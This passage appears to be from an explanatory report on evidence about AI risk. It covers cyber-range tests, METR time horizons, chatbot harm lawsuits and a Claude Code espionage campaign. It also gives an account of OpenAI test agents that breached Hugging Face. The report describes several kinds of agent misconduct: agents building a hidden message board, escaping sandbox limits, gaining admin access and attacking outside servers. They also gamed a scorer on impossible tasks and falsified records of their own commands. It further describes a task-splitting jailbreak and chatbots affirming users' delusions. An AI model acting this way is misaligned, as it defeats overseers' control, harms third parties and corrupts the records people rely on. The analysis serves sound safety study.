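AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply ask the released versions to do the same. This protection may be temporary, because users can remove safeguards from open-weight models, which AISI found in 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. A later comparison showed a smaller gap, though AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest advances.

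### Why network attacks gain so much from tools

Every step of these attacks takes place on a computer. The agent sends a command, gets the result within seconds, and can easily try again. It needs no physical materials, and a method that works on one network may work on others with the same weakness.

None of these tests had a text-only condition. A text-only model would complete none of the steps itself, so the useful comparison is with a person who types in whatever the model suggests. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but a rough calculation shows how slow working this way could be. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, many of which were probably the same text processed repeatedly. If only 1 percent were new text that the person had to read, that would be over half a million words, or about 36 hours of reading at 250 words a minute.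 The agent finished the whole attack in less than half that time.

An experienced attacker would skip most of that text and might spot a dead end sooner than the model. A chatbot's advice could still be valuable to them, and tools would mainly save them labour. Someone with no training would gain more from the tools, because the agent also makes decisions they couldn't make themselves.

### Attacks without defenders

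In the ranges that AISI used in April and May, a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack.

This makes a large difference to an attacker that depends on trial and error. Let q be the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds, and a the chance that a failed attempt alerts a defender who ends the attack. If the model can otherwise try as often as it likes, it gets past the step with probability

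q / (q + a · (1 − q)).

With q = 0.9 and no defenders, the model eventually completes all 32 steps every time. If each failure has a 20 percent chance of ending the attack, it completes them 49 percent of the time, and if the chance is 50 percent, it completes them 18 percent of the time. A model that knew about defenders might choose quieter methods, but it had no reason to on these ranges, so the results don't show how well it would do so.

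Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A test without defenders may be fairly realistic for the many organisations that have nobody watching their networks at night.

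The tests may also underestimate what the models can do. AISI expects that a better harness, a larger budget or guidance from a person could improve the results.

Solving a range is still far from causing a catastrophe. The goal in Zero Energy was to obtain one administrator's credentials. To do lasting harm, an attacker would have to use such access to stop something people depend on, then prevent its operators from restoring it. Staff at a real power station or hospital could disconnect machines, switch to manual work and call for help, none of which the simulation includes.

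### How long a task an agent can finish

METR uses time horizons to measure autonomy more generally. It gives agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long skilled people need for each. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. If t is the human working time for a task, the curve has the form

p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ),

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. If b = 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours would complete three-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 12 hours. It may finish such a task much faster than a person or, with many failed attempts, take longer.

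The choice of tasks affects the result considerably. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

Estimates of long horizons are especially uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally. The test contains few very long tasks, and METR has often had to guess how long people would need for them.

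METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The Information reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months (relayed by Faisal, 2026, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). In the full title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

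The models did worse when success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on problems that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but it is harder to train them this way to choose a good research question.

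In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart badly overstates what agents achieve in real work. He cites data from OpenAI and Google in which agents reliably complete only much shorter tasks, and says the gap is growing. Real work often depends on unwritten requirements and other people, which benchmarks leave out. This is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week.

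Models' poor performance on work unlike METR's checkable tasks is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because cyberattacks resemble those tasks. For example, an attacker usually finds out at once whether a password works. A longer criminal operation is closer to the work that models still do badly, because it involves decisions about whom to attack, when to wait and whom to trust.

### Agents that copy themselves

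An agent that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would be hard to switch off. To copy itself, it would need money or computing power, a copy of its weights, a way to install them on another machine, and the ability to keep that machine running. The Alignment Research Center was already looking for such abilities when GPT-4 hired its TaskRabbit worker.

Testers usually examine these components one at a time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, found that models had become much better at simplified versions of them, but judged that a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. When testers examine one component, they give the agent the results of the others, but in a real attempt every component would have to work. The agent would also have to deal with identity checks, bills and companies that investigate unusual activity.

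For an agent running on a commercial model, the weights are probably the hardest part to copy, since they are very large and the developer guards them. Open-weight models don't have this obstacle. The agent could also install only its harness on another computer and keep calling the original model over the internet, but the developer could then cut off its access.

AISI's judgement was about models that are now old. The later network results weaken it for the steps that require breaking into computers, but they are not evidence about whether an agent could pay its bills for months unnoticed.

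### When the next step is physical

In biology, a better design reduces the laboratory work, but someone still has to do the rest. The DRYLAB-Bench results allow a rough estimate of the reduction. If somebody needed a change from the riskiest tenth, and each proposal had the same independent chance of being one, they would have to make and test an average of 10 proposals when choosing at random, 4.7 with a model alone, and 4.3 with a model and tools. The model's own knowledge therefore cuts the laboratory work by about half, and adding tools saves less than half an attempt more.

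Each attempt in a biology laboratory takes materials, equipment and perhaps weeks of somebody's time. Few of the novices in the eight-week laboratory trial finished, even though they had all the equipment they needed. An agent attacking a network could make hundreds of attempts while a biologist waits to find out whether one has failed.

Physical work also gives other people a chance to intervene. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis, which turns a sequence on a computer into a molecule, as a natural place for safety checks because most people order their DNA from a supplier. But many checks look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can help design sequences that function the same way without resembling them. Designing such sequences was the hardest of the three tasks for the agents in ABC-Bench, though the expert biologists averaged only 0.22 on it.

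Laboratory robots could turn more of the physical work into tool calls. Chan and colleagues cite a two-armed robot, directed by language models, that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Growing cells was also the core task that novices in the laboratory trial succeeded at most often. Such a robot still needs a laboratory and someone to buy, supply and repair it, so its owner would have to be an accomplice or a business that does not check what its customers are making.

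## What deployed chatbots have done

Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, and some have harmed others or been harmed. Evidence about these cases comes from companies' investigations, lawsuits and studies of real conversations. The chatbots may have searched the web in some of these conversations, but the people involved carried out the harmful acts themselves.

### Fraud, propaganda and malware

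OpenAI publishes reports on users it has banned. According to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it disrupted and reported over 40 networks that broke its rules between February 2024 and October 2025. This number depends on how many investigators OpenAI employs and what they look for, so it doesn't show how common misuse is.

The people reported to have misused ChatGPT mostly wanted help with writing and programming. A scam network, apparently in Cambodia, tried to use it to work faster and make fewer errors, and an influence operation, probably from Russia, had it write prompts for other companies' video generators. Russian-language groups tried to improve programs that steal passwords or take control of a victim's computer, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) reports. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses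 of our models* (2026) cover scams, covert influence and the targeting of individuals, and none is about a biological or chemical weapon.

OpenAI found that these groups were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. That can still help a scammer a lot. If writing messages takes half his day, a chatbot that wrote them instantly would let him handle up to twice as many victims. But he would still need accounts, websites and a way to collect the money.

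The finding applies only to groups that OpenAI caught. More careful groups may have escaped notice, and no company monitors people who run open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that some groups use different models at different stages of their work. Each company may then see only a part that looks harmless, such as a translation.

The effects of influence operations are even harder to determine. For example, Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's match between comments from a single ChatGPT account and posts by six accounts on X. The match shows that somebody published the text, but not that anyone believed it. The large effects in the persuasion experiments came from whole conversations, while most people scroll past a comment in seconds.

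### Violent attacks

Several lawsuits claim that ChatGPT helped or encouraged people to kill. One concerns a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a victim's widow sued OpenAI, citing the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. She alleges that ChatGPT described in one reply what would bring a shooting more national attention. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role and that OpenAI denies any connection.

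A chat log records what ChatGPT wrote and when, but it isn't enough to determine whether the attacker would have acted differently without it. Shooting people requires little technical knowledge, so a chatbot would probably increase the risk more by encouraging someone who was hesitating than by giving information to someone who had already decided to attack.

Prosecutors in North Carolina charged a woman in 2025 with attempting to murder her husband, but they dropped the case in April 2026 because they considered the evidence insufficient. Her husband has since sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to poison him. No criminal court has found that she tried to kill him or that ChatGPT helped her.

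Lawyers in a third case say that ChatGPT deepened the mental health crisis of a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. They also say it failed to direct him to professional help. Their claim is about encouragement and neglect rather than practical help with an attack.

A company that runs a chatbot can read its users' conversations, so it might be able to warn the police. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for not reporting the violent ChatGPT activity of someone who later attacked a school, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that, in federal suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argues it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats. Unlike a therapist, who knows each patient, OpenAI would have to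 find a few dangerous people among hundreds of millions. If an automated check wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of 800 million weekly users, it would produce 8,000 false alarms a week. Human reviewers could dismiss many of these, but they would also have to decide whether each violent message was fiction, anger or a real plan.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious distress or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The table also applies the same shares to a billion users.

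| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At one billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap, because some users show more than one sign, so they do not add up to a total.

OpenAI warns that measuring rare events produces many false alarms. Let π be the true share of users in a crisis, s the share of them that the system detects, and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The share it flags is

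π · s + (1 − π) · f.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 0.01 percent of users are in a crisis, and the system detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.06 percent of the others. It would flag about 0.07 percent of users, the same share as in the table's first row, but the number of people in a crisis would be 80,000 instead of 560,000. The flagged count can also be too low, since some people in a crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

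The estimates count people who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, and some may have found help through it. How the model replies matters more, and OpenAI found that training can change its replies considerably. In difficult conversations about suicide, an automated grader judged 91 percent of an updated GPT-5 model's replies acceptable, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. In conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share rose from 27 to 92 percent.

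The second improvement may be overstated, because OpenAI graded the replies by the same definitions of desired behaviour that it had written and trained the model to meet. Clinicians found that the updated model gave 39 percent fewer undesirable replies than the older GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. This gain is smaller, but it was measured against a different model. The clinicians disagreed with each other about roughly a quarter of the replies.

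### The lawsuits over users' deaths and delusions

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. By December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordination lets one court manage trial preparation but does not decide whether the claims are true.

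The best-known case is Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. His parents say ChatGPT encouraged him and have presented his chat logs as evidence. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that his misuse or unauthorised use of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. Two adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, claim that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they developed psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). If their accounts are right, experiments with single conversations could badly underestimate the harm chatbots do to some users.

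The case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, is closer to the argument about flawed advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports her parents' allegation that GPT-4o wrote her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. She died in February 2026. A doctor would normally catch such a mistake, so if the allegation is true, the chatbot gave dangerous advice and also weakened the main check on it. OpenAI's spokesperson called the case heartbreaking and said the company had since discontinued the model.

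More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, according to OpenAI. If one in ten million of them died from following its advice, 30 people would die each week. Any benefits, such as persuading people to see a doctor in time, would also add up across that many users.

Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, and Florida had already done so in June. The October suits mainly claim that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Idaho's complaint alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The state suits are limited evidence about chatbots that only converse, because they also concern agents that broke into computers and because a complaint contains only one side's claims. OpenAI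 says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

### Conversations that weaken users' judgement

Lawsuits concern the worst outcomes, so they cannot show what happens in ordinary use. Anthropic researchers and their colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values.

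To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read the conversations. A small model discarded those with little relevance, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a test, over 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a person's. This standard is lenient, because two people choosing levels at random would meet it about 63 percent of the time. It also allows the model to confuse "moderate" with "severe", so the severe rates are rough.

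The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written. The table's last column assumes 100 million conversations a day.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 0.3% | 300,000 |
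| Signs that the user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against his or her values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

The last two rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

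Claude distorted users' beliefs more often by agreeing with what they already thought than by inventing facts, which it rarely did. In some conversations, it affirmed that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on the user, or that the user was a prophet. Some users then ended relationships, moved house or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of those whose beliefs had become distorted expressed no regret. These cases are better evidence that conversation can contribute to serious decisions than the lawsuits are, because nobody selected these cases in order to sue. But the users often already had their suspicions, and some might have acted on them even without Claude's agreement.

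Other users asked Claude what to do at every step. In long conversations about dating, it wrote complete messages and told users when to send them, and they sent them with little or no change. For a chatbot to cause a catastrophe by directing people, those people would have to do much of what these users did. But the users had their own aims, and the study reports no common purpose behind the conversations. The researchers grouped similar conversations, so they would probably have noticed if Claude had been steering many users towards the same goal.

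The argument about persuading very many people also depends on whether they come to hold the same false belief. A chatbot that agrees with everyone may convince one user that the neighbours are spies and another that he has a divine mission. Many such cases would be a serious public health problem, but they would not produce the shared belief that could start a war. The danger could be greater if many users already held the same false belief, for example about an ethnic minority, and the chatbot confirmed it to all of them.

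Competition may make such agreement hard to remove. Users gave more positive ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and developers still train models partly on people's preferences. Among conversations that users rated, the share with this potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed or different people had started to submit ratings.

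### What a comparison group would show

None of this evidence has a control group. Lonely, delusional or suicidal people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, so a high rate of distress among heavy users would not show that the chatbot caused it.

Suppose, as a round figure, that 10 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. Among 800 million users, that would be 80,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of these people would have mentioned their distress to it, and some of the conversations would look terrible afterwards. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 1 percent, it would cause or prevent 800 deaths a year, but only the deaths that occurred could lead to lawsuits. A collection of tragic cases therefore cannot show whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent, although a single chat log can show that a model replied dangerously.

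A company could learn more by giving an updated model to a random half of its users first and comparing signs of crisis in the two halves. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026 allows a cruder comparison of users before and after, but users who missed the old model could switch to another company's chatbot.

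## What agents with real access have done

Agents have broken into the computers of real companies. Sometimes a person told them to, which is misuse. In other cases, an agent attacked an outsider while working on a legitimate task, because of misalignment, a badly prepared test, or both.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group directed the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September 2025. It calls the group GTG-1002 and links it to the Chinese state. The company confirmed a handful of break-ins.

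The group's harness divided each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators claimed to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences, and each job looked legitimate by itself. Splitting up a harmful project this way may also explain why some agents refuse less often than chatbots.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

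The bottleneck calculation in Gwern's argument about tool AI implies that people who still do 10 to 20 percent of the work can run at most five to ten times as many operations as they could by hand. The real gain was probably smaller, because state-backed hackers already automated some of their work. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the data scientist Seun Ajao says that they have used automation for years. He finds Anthropic's account plausible but probably overstated.

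The estimate is also hard to check, because Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests and did not define a unit of tactical work. Counting requests can overstate a program's share of the work. An ordinary network scanner, for example, sends nearly all the requests in the scanning part of an attack without doing nearly all the work. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that she doubts the 90 percent figure and sees the operation as a hybrid in which people supervised the critical decisions. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University, thought the attacks were trivial but the extent to which the AI coordinated them was new.

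The operators also had to check Claude's claims, because it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle has probably shrunk since then, given how reliably newer models complete attacks on simulated networks.

This campaign depended above all on the system's ability to run commands on machines connected to the internet. A chatbot could have suggested the same commands, but nobody could have copied them from a chat window as fast as the system ran them, which at its peak was several operations per second. Stored notes also let the system resume an attack after several days without a person explaining what it had already done.

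The group used a model that ran on Anthropic's computers, so the company could see the activity, ban the accounts and warn the victims. As with the misuse of chatbots, the public record probably leaves out more careful attackers who run open-weight models on their own hardware.

### The test behind the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The benchmark, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified weakness and obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes. It switched off the classifiers that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

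Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not lead to the flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent were impossible, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If both figures are right, models must have obtained some flags in ways the test did not intend.

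About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. Some agents also had budgets large enough for them to work for days.

The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they could all download software from the same internal store. They used the store to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, and the breach could not have happened without it. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions, and the agents had the affordance to do this but not the permission.

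OpenAI had already seen agents misuse the store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for each other in the store during training, and later reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed an agent doing both |
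| 26 and 27 June | Took administrator control of the store during an ExploitGym test | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 and 5 July | Used the store so heavily that it failed | Staff discovered the takeover and shut the store down |
| 6 and 7 July | Lost their old messages, because the replacement store was empty | OpenAI fixed the known weaknesses and resumed testing |

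The people in charge of responding to incidents did not yet know that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered.

### From a request for help to an attack

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in the new store and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

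The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. METR describes one agent with a large remaining budget that took over another agent's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but might produce useful information for the others, and agents acting as recruiters pressured those with little budget left.

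The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into its target. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not included such a check, but the agents spent much of their later effort trying to pass one by deception.

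On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board. Agents began to break into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

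Unlike human accomplices, nearly all the recruits were copies of one model, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade most of the others. The agents also needed no human intermediaries, because all the work took place on computers.

### Damage and discovery

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI. They copied four private code repositories, took internal login credentials and read some private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They altered one private repository, but the change never reached the company's products. They also broke into a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running and used it as a base.

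Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. It had already informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected.

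Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own systems, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

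OpenAI's monitoring identified the attackers a week after the attack had ended, and only because agents had also attacked OpenAI. The company removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves. Over the following days it shut down the main research model and closely related models, and it found one remaining version as late as 29 July.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

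OpenAI says the agents were looking online for the answers to their tasks. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get a passing grade on impossible tasks. METR's account fits the sequence of events better, since the agents could already calculate the flags and many had concluded that their task had no legitimate solution.

METR's evidence also has a weakness, because it relies heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Three investigators had six days to study about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had the model do most of the reading. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

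Both accounts agree that the agents wanted a good score and did not want to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) also suggests that they may not have considered their actions cheating. It quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But Hugging Face saw mainly what the agents did on its servers, while METR could study their written reasoning. In that reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined because it might help the others.

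The impossible tasks clearly played a large part. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. The extra time gave them more chances to find tools they were not supposed to have.

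Training had made the research model more likely to pursue its goal in forbidden ways. OpenAI found cases in which the model had been rewarded for doing so. In one, an agent had to recreate a program it was not allowed to see, but it got access to the original and copied it. Attempts to get around the limits of the environment became more common over one of the model's training runs. This is the first kind of misalignment that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which the measured goal is a poor stand-in for the intended one.

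Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. In about 7 percent of the records METR studied, some of the commands shown are not the ones that ran. All the examples it found were small tests, and in their reasoning the agents mentioned fooling the automatic scorer but not people. However, human investigators rely on the same records, and METR acknowledges it might have missed more skilful falsification.

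### Other breaches during tests

In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found them by reviewing about 481 million transcripts, according to The New Indian Express. The company had connected the tests to the internet by mistake and had switched off the safeguards that its released models use.

The models could reach real systems only because they had accidentally been given internet access. They did not have to break out of anything, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret than that of OpenAI's agents. If a model is instructed to attack a practice network and assumes that everything it can reach belongs to that network, attacking a real company is closer to an error than to misalignment, though the company suffers the same intrusion.

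In AISI's July 2026 cyber tests, agents with live internet access acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. All the runs used the same challenge, with seven models, and the agents took 19 such actions in total, according to The New Indian Express. AISI reported no resulting harm. Without internet access, the agents could not have reached anyone outside the test.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that one of its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during testing, though it says the model did not access any personal health data. This again required a connection to the outside world, since a model limited to text could at most have suggested that somebody visit those websites.

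### The United Nations panel's interpretation

The United Nations General Assembly has set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 independent experts. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the panel, summarises its first brief, which was published in September 2026 and concerns the Hugging Face breach. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says the breach combined "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it".

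In this case, the goal was to get a passing score by whatever means worked. The capability was the models' skill at finding previously unknown weaknesses. The environment gave them a shared store, long running times and no effective monitoring. A text-only model could have had the same goal and much of the same knowledge, but it would have had to persuade a person to carry out the attack.

The panel defines loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, the breach was a partial and temporary loss of control. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents, and for several days it did not know what they were doing. But Hugging Face could lock them out, and OpenAI could switch them off once it understood what was happening.

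The panel draws the immediate lesson that basic security practices were neglected and that safeguards are not keeping pace with what models can do. It is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take that uncertainty as a sign that agents will remain controllable.

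### Reasons for a calmer reading

None of these incidents caused mass harm, and all the break-ins except the spying campaign happened during tests. The testers had often removed safeguards on purpose, and in several cases they had failed to isolate the agents properly. Many of the agents had been told to hack something, so hacking the wrong target was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent told to book train tickets.

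OpenAI calls the breach an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and harness its customers use, and the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of its previous level. A separate model that reviews risky actions before they take effect would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the cases OpenAI checked.

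These results are encouraging, though they come from the company whose safeguards were tested. A hundredfold reduction can still leave many incidents. If one agent in 20 would attack an outsider under test conditions, one in 2,000 would still do so with the safeguards, or 500 in a million runs. But those 500 would be scattered across the million runs and might never find each other. OpenAI's agents shared credentials, tools and discoveries, so a much smaller group might not have got into Hugging Face.

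The attack was more of an "outlier" in its size than in the behaviour behind it. Since May, agents had been leaving each other notes and looking for forbidden routes to the internet during ordinary training tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had a general tendency to set up unauthorised message boards. The faulty test gave far more agents a reason and the time to act on this existing tendency.

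These were tests, but that is also only partly reassuring. A company has to test a model before it knows which safeguards the model needs, so its least restricted agents will often be its newest and least understood ones. OpenAI's test also involved real servers belonging to Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

The number of incidents that become known depends on more than how readily agents misbehave. It is roughly

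N · o · a · d,

where N is the number of runs, o the share that give the agent an opportunity, a the share of opportunities it takes, and d the share of those cases that somebody detects and makes public. People who ask how dangerous agents are usually want to know a, but the published figures seldom allow anyone to calculate it.

Anthropic's four incidents amount to one in about 120 million transcripts, while AISI's ten runs amount to one in 12. The rates differ by a factor of about ten million, but the models could be equally well behaved, because the difference could come from how often they had an opportunity to misbehave. If one in ten million of Anthropic's transcripts offered an opportunity, there were about 48 opportunities, and the models took 8 percent of them, the same share as in AISI's runs. If one in a thousand did, the models took fewer than one in 100,000. AISI's figure does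 not generalise either, because it comes from one challenge and combines seven models that may behave quite differently.

Even in a single well-studied incident, the share of agents that attacked depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the total. But they were 58 percent of the agents that used the message board, and more than 90 percent of those that had been on the board for some time when the attack began. Because the agents influenced each other, the breach counts as closer to one independent observation than 700 when estimating how often such attacks happen.

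METR had documented 44 incidents in which large developers' agents went against what users wanted, escaped from a test environment or invented results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face was therefore not the only case. Because this is a count and not a rate, it does not show whether agents are becoming less reliable, since the number of agents at work and the effort spent looking for incidents have both grown.

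The absence of mass harm is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 44 independent incidents all end without it, the chance that the next one causes it could still be as high as 6.6 percent, because

(1 − 0.066)⁴⁴ ≈ 0.05.

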